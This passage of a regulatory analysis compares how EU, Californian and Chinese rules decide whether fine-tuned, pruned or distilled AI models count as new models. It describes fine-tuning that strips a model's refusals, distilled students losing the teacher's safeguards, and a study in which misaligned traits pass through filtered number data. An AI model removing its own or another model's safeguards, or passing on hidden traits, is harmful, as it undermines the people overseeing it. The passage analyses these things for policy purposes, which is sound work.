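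Hacker and Holweg's retrieval example is the maintenance assistant described earlier, which consults outdated documentation. Nobody trained anything, so the compute threshold does not apply. A scan would find a serious risk to workers, but Hacker and Holweg conclude that the company does not become a model provider. An Article 55 evaluation would often compare the assistant's answers with the documents in its database, so it would not reveal that the documents were wrong. Liability law already gives the company a reason to choose the right documents. The two would make an exception only where the consequences could be catastrophic, for instance in a nuclear power plant.

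This result is sensible, but after finding a major risk, the company must still decide whether the fault would lie in the model or in the rest of the product, and whether regulating the model would add anything to liability law. Two competent firms could easily reach different answers. The nuclear exception is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it, because an Article 55 evaluation is no more likely to detect an outdated manual in a power plant than in a factory.

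The scan has a more serious weakness when the training data looks harmless. A firm that reviews legal documents is unlikely to see a major risk in them, yet training on such documents sharply reduced refusals in the two Llama models described earlier. A firm that knows about those experiments ought to flag the risk, but it would then have to flag nearly every fine-tune, which would bring back the strict rule that Hacker and Holweg wanted to avoid. The firm would probably learn more by running the same few hundred harmful requests through the model before and after training than by reading the documents more closely.

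#### The burden on small firms

Small firms could follow a shorter procedure under the proposal, with a consequence scan, an established code of conduct and documentation based on templates. Their liability for any harm would stay the same. Hacker and Holweg would also like legislators to replace the choice between full provider duties and none with duties that depend on the size of the modification. Firms that made substantial modifications would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Firms that made minor ones would record their scan and could skip the testing.

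Companies already spend money working out their legal status. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, using its own prompts and its customers' documents. The company was unsure whether selling the product under its own brand made it a model provider. It consulted a compliance firm, concluded that it was not one, and decided to keep technical documentation anyway. Hacker and Holweg's branding rule might have led to a different answer. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, obtained a legal opinion on its role under the Act, although it does not alter the models it uses.

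Neither company had changed any weights. A template-based scan would probably cost such firms less than the advice they bought, if the regulator accepted it without much argument. It would be a larger burden for a firm that fine-tunes a new version every week, since each version needs its own scan.

### Measuring how much the model's behaviour changed

A regulator could also test the original and the derivative and compare the results directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways to do this. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position. It is part of a series, and the work behind that series informed the Commission's guidelines, according to AI Watch (2025), a Commission website. The guidelines ultimately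 relied on compute.

The method they prefer uses a capability profile, a set of scores for four broad cognitive domains such as logical reasoning. The profile comes from a companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Each test question carries a rating for how much it demands of each ability, and the model's scores depend on how its success rate falls as the demands rise. The regulator then adds up the differences between the two profiles:

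distance = |*O*₁ − *M*₁| + |*O*₂ − *M*₂| + |*O*₃ − *M*₃| + |*O*₄ − *M*₄|

Here *O* stands for the original model's scores and *M* for the modified model's. Suppose the original model scores 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 2.5, and fine-tuning changes them to 3.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 2.5. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. If a second firm then raises the second score by another 0.4, the distance from the original grows to 1.0.

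Small changes therefore accumulate as long as they don't reverse each other. This would help with the chain of three firms that each stay just below the one-third threshold, because the regulator could compare the last model with the first without knowing how much compute anyone used. If a later firm undoes an earlier change, the distance shrinks, whereas total compute can only rise. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single difference, but a regulator who did that could miss a model that had changed moderately in every domain.

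#### Comparing individual answers

The other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, correcting for the agreement one would expect by chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would still choose the same option about 65% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they agree on 90% of questions, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Anyone with the weights can obtain those probabilities, but a company that hosts its model may not disclose them.

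The two methods can give opposite results. A derivative might get the same share of questions right at every difficulty level but make different mistakes, which would lower the agreement score without changing the profile. Another might give identical answers to all the easier questions but do far better on the hardest ones, which would change the profile a lot and the agreement score only a little. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because regulators could reuse the tests that establish whether a model is general-purpose. The researchers see the question-by-question method as more useful for changes in one field, although its results depend heavily on the choice of questions.

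#### No threshold, and no measure of willingness

Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for either method. They regard the threshold as a policy choice, which regulators should base partly on how many derivatives would count as new models at each possible value. A modifier who calculated a distance of 0.6 today would therefore still not know whether the modified model counted as new.

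A regulator could eventually choose a number. The harder problem is that the profile covers only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may be as good at logic as before, so its distance from the original could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's inclinations, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of inclinations but leave the details to future work. Without that profile, the method would probably miss most of the misaligned derivatives described in the previous section. The method would also give little weight to a gain in one narrow skill, even a dangerous one.

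Testing every derivative would be expensive, so the study also considers cheaper proxies such as money spent, compute, and the amount and variety of data. A regulator could take a common technique, apply it at different strengths to several models and measure how much each profile changed. For quantisation, that might mean storing three models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. If the strength of the technique reliably predicted the change, the regulator could set a threshold that modifiers could check without running any tests.

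This would spare thousands of small firms from repeating the same measurements, and most derivatives probably come from a few popular techniques. It seems promising for quantisation, where the number of bits describes most of what the modifier did. Fine-tuning is less predictable because its effects depend heavily on the data. Pacchiardi and colleagues are themselves sceptical that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model. Without such a guarantee, predetermined change plans would also be of limited use.

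### Looking at what the modifier knew

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for governments. A government can regulate those who modify models, make original developers guard against harmful modifications, or add no binding rules and rely on guidance and liability law.

Regulating those who modify models lets officials act against whoever made the dangerous change, but the number of modifiers makes this difficult. More than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models by the end of 2023, up from more than 1,000 early that year. Some firms might leave the market because of the cost of complying, and others might ignore the rules because they don't expect anyone to check.

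Regulating original developers involves far fewer companies. A developer could vet its customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, or block jobs that use more than, say, 10% of the original compute. It could also leave a safety margin in its tests to allow for likely modifications. But a developer worried about liability might forbid harmless changes too. Many of these measures are also impractical once the weights are public. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the training that the rules forbade the parent to do.

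Guidance is quick to issue and cheap to follow, but easy to ignore. Liability law can deal with dangers no one foresaw, but only after they have caused harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, alongside the duties on original developers described earlier. Governments should then monitor whether modified models cause harm before placing duties on modifiers. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to show that a modification caused it.

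#### A test for modifiers

If harm did become common, they suggest a test that would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. Modifiers would take on duties if they knowingly or intentionally altered the model's safeguards significantly, or if they had other reasons to believe that their modification could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute.

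For compute, they suggest starting with a very high threshold, such as 10% of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. Applied to the EU's systemic-risk class, this would be 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary fine-tune uses far less, but for Llama 3.1 405B the one-third test allows about 13 times as much.

A modifier that met the test would have to register with the authorities and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had added enough safeguards to bring the risk down. It could do so by showing that the original developer's safety case still held. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Building on the original one would save work, as a supplemental certificate does in aviation.

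This test deals with deliberate removal of safeguards better than any compute threshold, because it applies even if the job cost a dollar. It works poorly when a modifier weakens safeguards by accident. The firm that trained a model on legal documents did not know it had weakened the model's refusals, and will not find out unless it tests them. A firm that avoids testing could therefore be better off than a careful competitor. Regulators could reduce this problem by stating that certain kinds of training always give a modifier reason to suspect a change. Williams and colleagues accept that their general criteria leave a lot to the modifier's judgement, and think the variety of possible modifications makes this necessary.

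The test also has a gap, because someone who greatly improves a model that was too weak to be regulated has no duties, however dangerous the result. Williams and colleagues recognise that a less advanced model could become dangerous in this way, but they want rules on modifiers to support the main regime without extending it to more models.

### Compute and cost in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

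A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The firm that fine-tuned it would then have taken on the full duties of a developer. For an original model trained with just above 10^26 operations, the compute threshold is about 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one-third. Because the threshold was a fixed number of operations, it would have been only 3% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^27.

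Below that line, the bill used a second category, the "covered model derivative". The category included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning. It also included some fine-tuned copies, but the final text is confusing about which ones. The text describes a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

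Read literally, this leaves out cheap fine-tunes. If a firm can rent H100 chips for $2 an hour each and run them at half their peak speed, $10 million buys about 9 × 10^24 operations. Only fine-tunes between that figure and 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as derivatives, and very few firms fine-tune at that scale.

Lawyers gave incompatible descriptions of the category. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, said it included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and mentioned no minimum cost. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, said the fine-tuning had to use at least that much compute and cost more than $10 million, which would make such copies covered models as well. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that whether a fine-tuned copy counted as a new covered model originally depended on compute alone. Legislators apparently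 added the $10 million condition to both definitions later.

Under the bill's literal wording, someone who spent a few hundred dollars training a model to stop refusing requests would also have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative. If they had achieved the same result by editing the weights directly, without new data, the copy would probably have been a derivative, because the bill defined fine-tuning as training on additional data. A court might have avoided this odd result by treating a fine-tuned copy inside an app as a copy combined with other software.

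#### What the original developer answered for

The category mattered because the original developer kept some responsibility for derivatives. Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the developer had to plan for modifications before it began training. In its safety protocol, the developer had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later changes. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a chemical weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

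SB 1047's other duties covered only the derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to protect these from theft and be able to shut them down, but it did not have to be able to shut down copies running on other people's computers. Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill would not apply to people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, unless they trained a covered model themselves or rented out a very large computing cluster.

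Developers of open-weight models had more reason to object. They would have had to judge before release what strangers might do with the weights, without being able to screen those strangers or withdraw copies afterwards. Since a modifier can remove refusals for a few dollars, a developer could hardly have relied on refusal training as evidence of reasonable care. A cautious company might have decided that publishing a capable model was not worth the legal risk, and researchers and small firms that depend on such models would then have lost access to them.

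The final bill partly met this objection. Its standard of reasonable care is an ordinary legal one and does not require a developer to prevent every misuse. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and it passed responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned the model on a large enough scale. But the central demand remained, and it was strictest for the most capable open-weight models. An early version had been more explicit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it counted dangerous capabilities even if they would appear only after fine-tuning or other later changes.

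### Does California's SB 53 cover a downstream fine-tuner?

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, imposes lighter duties and covers derivatives in less detail. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in it.

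The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each of these large developers to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they need not publish a framework, so they may never state a criterion. This gives companies a lot of freedom, although outsiders can compare the large developers' stated criteria with what they do.

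These duties fall only on a "frontier developer", and a downstream fine-tuner is probably not one. The definition refers to computing power that "the person has used", and the fine-tuner did not use the original developer's chips. On this more natural reading, the law covers a modifier only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which would cost about $110 million at the rental price assumed above. One could argue instead that a fine-tuner inherits the original developer's compute, because later fine-tuning counts towards a model's total.

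The resulting gap is wider than the one in the EU. A firm could take a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and add another 9 × 10^25, or 75%. That modification would exceed the Commission's one-third threshold, but the firm would have no duties under SB 53. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company added 4 × 10^25, the result could be a frontier model that has no frontier developer.

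Under SB 53, making a frontier model available for others to modify counts as deploying it, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable and material risks from deployment. A large developer that publishes a model's weights should therefore arguably consider what modifiers are likely to do with them. This duty is much weaker than the one in SB 1047, because the developer has to describe its assessments but does not have to withhold a model it considers too risky.

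California is unlikely to extend the law to small modifiers soon. Amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass them. The law directs the department to reserve the term "frontier developer" for companies at the frontier. Legislators did acknowledge that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

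### China's filing rules for services

Chinese regulators avoid most of these calculations by regulating the service offered to the public. The main rules are the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other bodies. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses a model without offering such a service is exempt.

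In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must go through a filing procedure. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide to the procedure, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two routes. In a full filing, the provincial office sends the application to the national regulator, which publishes a number for each service that passes. A lighter registration is available for services that directly call an already filed model, through an API (an interface for sending requests to another company's software) or otherwise.

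A retrieval system that sends its requests to a filed model should therefore need only registration. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, from the vendor AppInChina, gives the same advice for products that use a filed model directly. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) pointed out soon after the measures appeared that a firm can't avoid the rules altogether by putting its own interface around someone else's model. A firm that sells only to businesses may not be exempt either, for example if a customer uses the product to answer questions from the public. Even a test version may fall under the rules if it has enough users.

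The two routes are harder to apply to fine-tuned models. A firm that downloads a filed model, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own servers is no longer directly calling the model that the authorities examined. Under that wording, the firm would probably need a full filing, however little it had changed the model. This is less clear if the original developer hosts the fine-tuned version, because the firm still accesses it through the developer's interface.

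The published totals don't settle the question because they do not separate models that companies built from scratch from those they fine-tuned. The national regulator had filed 439 services by 30 June 2025, and local offices had registered another 233 applications that called already-filed models, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). By 1 November the figures were 611 and 306, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), so about two-thirds had used the full filing route.

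This approach gives the authorities a named company for each public service without requiring them or the company to calculate compute or compare profiles. It can also cover a cheap fine-tune that weakened a model's refusals. But a firm may face the full procedure after a trivial change. The rules also don't cover people who modify a model for private use, and it's unclear whether someone who only uploads altered weights for others to download is providing a service.

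### One derivative under every test

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and, at the rental price used above, cost about $135 million. The company has also completed a filing in China. A small firm downloads the model, fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of legal text and offers it to the public as a legal assistant in the EU, California and China. The fine-tuning uses 6 × 10^20 operations, or 1/200,000 of the original compute, and costs less than $1,000.

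In one version of the example, the training weakens the model's refusals and the firm doesn't notice. In the other, the firm deliberately removes the refusals by adding a few hundred training examples, at almost no extra cost. The table shows whether the firm would take on new duties for the model in each case. For SB 1047, which was vetoed, it shows what would apply if the bill had become law.

| Test | Who measures | Refusals weakened by accident | Refusals removed on purpose |
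|---|---|---|---|
| One-third test | The firm | No | Not on the compute figure alone |
| Compute and consequence scanning | The firm | Only if its scan detects the change | Yes |
| Joint Research Centre framework | Whoever tests both versions | Probably not, and no threshold exists | Probably not, and no threshold exists |
| Test suggested by Williams and colleagues | The firm, with any warnings from the original developer | Only if it had reason to suspect the change | Yes |
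| SB 1047 | The firm for compute and cost, the original developer for risk | No, and the original developer's responsibility is unclear | No, and the original developer's responsibility is unclear |
| SB 53 | Each developer, for its own compute | No | No |
| China's filing rules | The firm applies and the authorities review | Probably a full filing | Probably a full filing |

The two tests that distinguish the deliberate case from the accidental one both depend on the firm to report itself. A business that sells a legal assistant under its own name might report itself, because a customer or competitor could expose it. Someone who removes a model's refusals to misuse it has no such incentive, and if they work privately on downloaded weights, the authorities may never learn the derivative exists.

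## Is a distilled model a new model?

The tests described so far compare a derivative with an original that somebody changed. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of the original, called the teacher, without changing the teacher's weights. A regulator who measures how much the developer modified the approved model will therefore find no change, even if the student can do most of the things that made the regulator want to test the teacher.

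### How a student learns from a teacher

Before it produces each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In one form of distillation, the developer runs both models on the same text and adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) × ln(*p*ₜ(*v*) ÷ *p*ₛ(*v*))

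Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *p*ₛ(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with". The teacher gives "food" 70%, "water" 20% and "milk" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.085. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, which contains only a single next word.

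In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them like any other text:

loss = −ln *p*ₛ(*x*)

Here *x* is the token that the teacher produced. One answer carries much less information than a full set of probabilities. Over many answers, though, the teacher produces each token about as often as its probabilities imply, so the training pushes the student towards those probabilities.

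A developer can train a student model to match the teacher's output probabilities only if it has the teacher's weights or a host that discloses those probabilities. Training on text requires only the teacher's answers, so a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities even if the company that made it keeps the weights secret.

### Which model is the original?

A firm that trains a student model from random weights, entirely on text generated by a teacher model, has developed a new model rather than modified an existing one. If the student is general-purpose, the firm has all the duties of a provider once it puts the student on the EU market.

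It is much cheaper to download a small open-weight model that already writes fluently and train it on the teacher's answers. Under the one-third test, the downloaded model is then the original and the extra training is the modification. The teacher does not appear in the calculation, so the result is the same whether the firm took the answers from the most capable model in the world or paid people to write them.

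Treating the teacher as the original model wouldn't help. Nobody modified the teacher, so the wording doesn't fit, and the ratio would usually be even smaller because training a teacher tends to take far more compute than training its student.

Hacker and Holweg think distillation generally creates a new model. A student can differ from its teacher in how well it reasons, how often it invents facts and how sensitive it is to the wording of a question, so its risks can differ too. They think this is even clearer when one company distils another's model, however similarly the two models behave. The student's developer would then take on the full duties and could not document only a modification. The teacher's developer would not have to give the student's developer the help that Article 25 requires for altered high-risk systems.

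This approach identifies who is responsible for the student, but it is hard to reconcile with the one-third test when the student began as someone else's open-weight model. It also doesn't determine whether the student belongs in the stricter class for systemic risk, which depends first on how the Commission counts compute.

### Counting the teacher's work

The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even from the cumulative total that determines whether the Act presumes systemic risk, but it counts the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher.

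| Compute used for | Ordinary count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | No | No |
| Generating private training text, including discarded answers | Probably not | Yes |
| Generating training text that is publicly accessible | No | Not required |
| Training the student on that text | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights the student starts from | Yes, as part of the student's total | Yes |

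A practical reason to leave out the teacher's training is that one large model can have hundreds of students, and counting its compute towards each would put even a tiny chatbot in the stricter class. But the total then omits most of the compute that made the student's abilities possible.

Suppose a firm builds a student with 200 billion parameters from random weights and trains it on 6 trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Generating the text takes about another 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the student poses systemic risk. The total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the teacher, which would exceed the threshold by itself.

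If the firm published the 6 trillion tokens, it could leave out the compute used to generate them and report 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission allows this exclusion because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. That justifies the exclusion for a developer who collects the text from the web, but not for the firm that generated it. Publishing the tokens would leave the student just as capable and give everyone else the data to train another.

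Compute is also hard to count for a firm that buys answers from a closed model. To estimate the compute used to generate those answers, the firm needs to know how many parameters the teacher uses for each token, which leading developers rarely disclose. The Commission provides fallback thresholds for a modifier that does not know the original model's training compute, but no equivalent for a distiller that does not know the teacher's size.

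### DeepSeek's small reasoning models

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek built four of these on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two on Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate how little compute the distillation took.

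The training set had 804,745 samples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek went through the set two or three times, for a total of 8.6 to 12.9 billion training tokens. These are estimates, because Qwen and Llama models divide text into tokens differently from DeepSeek's.

Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, so distilling each Qwen student used between 0.05% and 0.07% of the compute used to train its base model. The share would be slightly smaller for the base models that Alibaba gave extra maths training. For the student built on Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens according to *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026), the share is between 0.06% and 0.09%. DeepSeek would have needed about 500 to 700 times as much training to reach a third of the compute used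 to train a Qwen base model.

For the smallest student, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, generating the training data took more compute than training on it. R1, the teacher, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating 4.3 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly three or four times as much as training the student on them. DeepSeek also sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. If it kept one in ten, generation took 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 2% of the compute used to train the base model. Even on the cumulative count, the modification is therefore far below a third of that compute.

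DeepSeek also used the same samples to train R1, and the Commission does not explain how to treat data used to train several models. A developer could count all the compute used to generate the data towards each model or divide it between them. The choice makes no difference here, but it could for the 200-billion-parameter student above if its developer had used the same text for two models.

Distillation made the students much more capable. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems. DeepSeek had also trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and that version solved 47.0%. The smallest student solved 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a far larger model from the previous year. All six students outperformed the instruction-tuned versions of the models they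 started from.

A change this large could well be "significant" under the Commission's governing test, but DeepSeek was not the provider of a new model under the one-third criterion. Alibaba and Meta would not be responsible for the students either, because they had no part in the distillation. Leaving these students unsupervised probably did little harm, but the same method would also work with a more dangerous subject than competition mathematics.

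### When a company distils its own model

Leading developers routinely distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The Commission treats everything the original provider develops from a large pre-training run as part of the same model. It defines "model" broadly because, in its view, techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

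This works well when the student starts from the same pre-trained weights as the teacher. For instance, DeepSeek trained R1 partly on text from an earlier version of R1, and it would be odd to call every such step a new model. The case is less clear when a company pre-trains a smaller student separately and then trains it on the teacher's answers, because the student is then developed using the results of both its own pre-training run and the teacher's.

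This student probably counts as a separate model. The Commission defines the start of a model's life as the large training run that builds its general abilities, and the student has had its own. The two models also differ in size, training data and results, so even a single set of documents would have to describe them separately. The case is harder if the company trains the student on the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, as Google did with its Gemma 3 models. Even then, the run builds the student's general abilities from random weights, so it seems to fit the Commission's definition.

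A company could prefer to treat a student as a separate model when its teacher is recent, but as part of the same model when its teacher is older. If the teacher poses systemic risk and the student is part of the same model, the company must include the student in its continuing risk assessment. For a separate student with cumulative compute below 10^25 FLOP, the company will usually have only the ordinary duties. But if the teacher was on the market before August 2025, treating a new student as part of the same model gives the company until August 2027 to comply.

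#### Pruning and then distilling

Developers sometimes make a student by removing the layers or other parts of the teacher that seem to matter least. This damages the model, and they then train what remains to match the full model's probabilities. The student keeps some of the teacher's weights and has no pre-training run of its own. If the original provider does this, the student fits the lifecycle rule fairly well.

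When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights toward the model's cumulative total. Suppose a firm prunes Llama 3.1 405B to 200 billion parameters and trains it on 100 billion tokens. That training takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the total also includes Meta's 3.8 × 10^25, which puts the pruned model far above the systemic-risk threshold. The 200-billion-parameter student that learned only from the teacher's text could fall below the threshold, even if the two models performed equally well.

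If the firm is not Meta, it has used only 0.3% of the original compute, so it does not meet the one-third criterion. Pruning also cuts the compute needed to train on each token by about half, so the firm could use about 10.6 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, instead of 5.2 trillion for the full-sized model.

At some point, the pruned model must stop being a version of the teacher. If a company kept a tenth of the weights and trained them on 10 trillion tokens, little of the original training might survive, and the retraining would resemble a pre-training run. The Commission sets no limit for the original provider, so the company could still call the result the same model.

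### What the student inherits

Students do not acquire all of a teacher's abilities equally. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, nearly three times as many as its smallest student. A small model can learn to write proofs in the teacher's style without being able to complete many of them. A student also learns mainly what the training questions cover, so a firm that asks the teacher only about chemistry may get a model that is fairly good at chemistry but has learned little else from the teacher.

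Distillation can leave the student with none of the teacher's safeguards. If the student trains only on the teacher's helpful answers, its training data contains no refusals. Distillers also have a commercial reason to leave refusals out, because refusals don't show how to solve a problem.

The order of DeepSeek's training shows how this can happen even when no one intends to remove safeguards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples came from a version of the model that had completed only the first stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did its main harmlessness training later, in a second stage, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, so the reasoning samples could not reflect it. The other 200,000 general-task samples may have included some refusals, but a regulator that tested the finished R1 would still have learned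 little about how the students responded to dangerous requests.

#### Traits hidden in ordinary data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can inherit a preference from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

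The same thing happened with more worrying traits. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, Qwen2.5 7B did not pick up GPT-4.1 nano's preferences when trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano generated. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, apparently because they started from the same initial weights.

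Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for this condition. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its new trait. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on some piece of text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small step of training to close that gap changes the student's weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is:

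Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the two models start with unrelated weights, the same change can affect each one differently, so the argument fails. It also covers only a single small step, so the experiments are better evidence about full training runs.

Subliminal learning probably had little effect on DeepSeek's students, because they had different base models from R1. The risk is greater when a company trains a new version of a model on an older version's outputs, because the two often share a base. A pruned student starts with many of the teacher's weights, so it might also be affected, but the experiments did not cover that case.

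These results make it harder to rely on the kind of consequence scan that Hacker and Holweg propose. A developer could read every line of a dataset of numbers and reasonably conclude that nothing in it was dangerous. The developer would also need to know which model generated the numbers and whether that model had any hidden problems.

### Distilling without permission

Companies that sell access to a model often forbid customers to use its answers to train competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms. It put the total at more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation the next day.

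| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

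Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the resulting model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. The statement describes this evidence but does not include records that would let outsiders check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for US export controls on advanced chips.

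DeepSeek had earlier responded to similar suspicions about OpenAI's models in a revised version of the R1 paper. It said that it had not deliberately included synthetic data when pre-training R1's base model, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's accusation came later and concerned a different company, so this statement does not answer it. But the statement shows how difficult it is to define a distilled model, because almost any developer that trains on recent web text will include some answers written by other models.

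The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model gained. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the samples it used to train its own R1 students, and an exchange doesn't necessarily become a training example. But a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a student more than a million routine ones. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which lets a student learn from scores without imitating the teacher's text.

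Anthropic's main safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible for the reasons given above, but Anthropic offers no test results for the models concerned. A developer can also add its own safety training after distillation, whether or not it had permission to distil. Permission matters for contract law but is weak evidence of how dangerous the student is.

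If the teacher's approval covered the student, a company could get its model approved by breaking another company's terms. If the teacher's developer were legally responsible for the student, Anthropic would have to document and assess models made against its wishes, without access to their weights. Treating the student as a new model avoids both problems and puts the legal duties on the company that made it.

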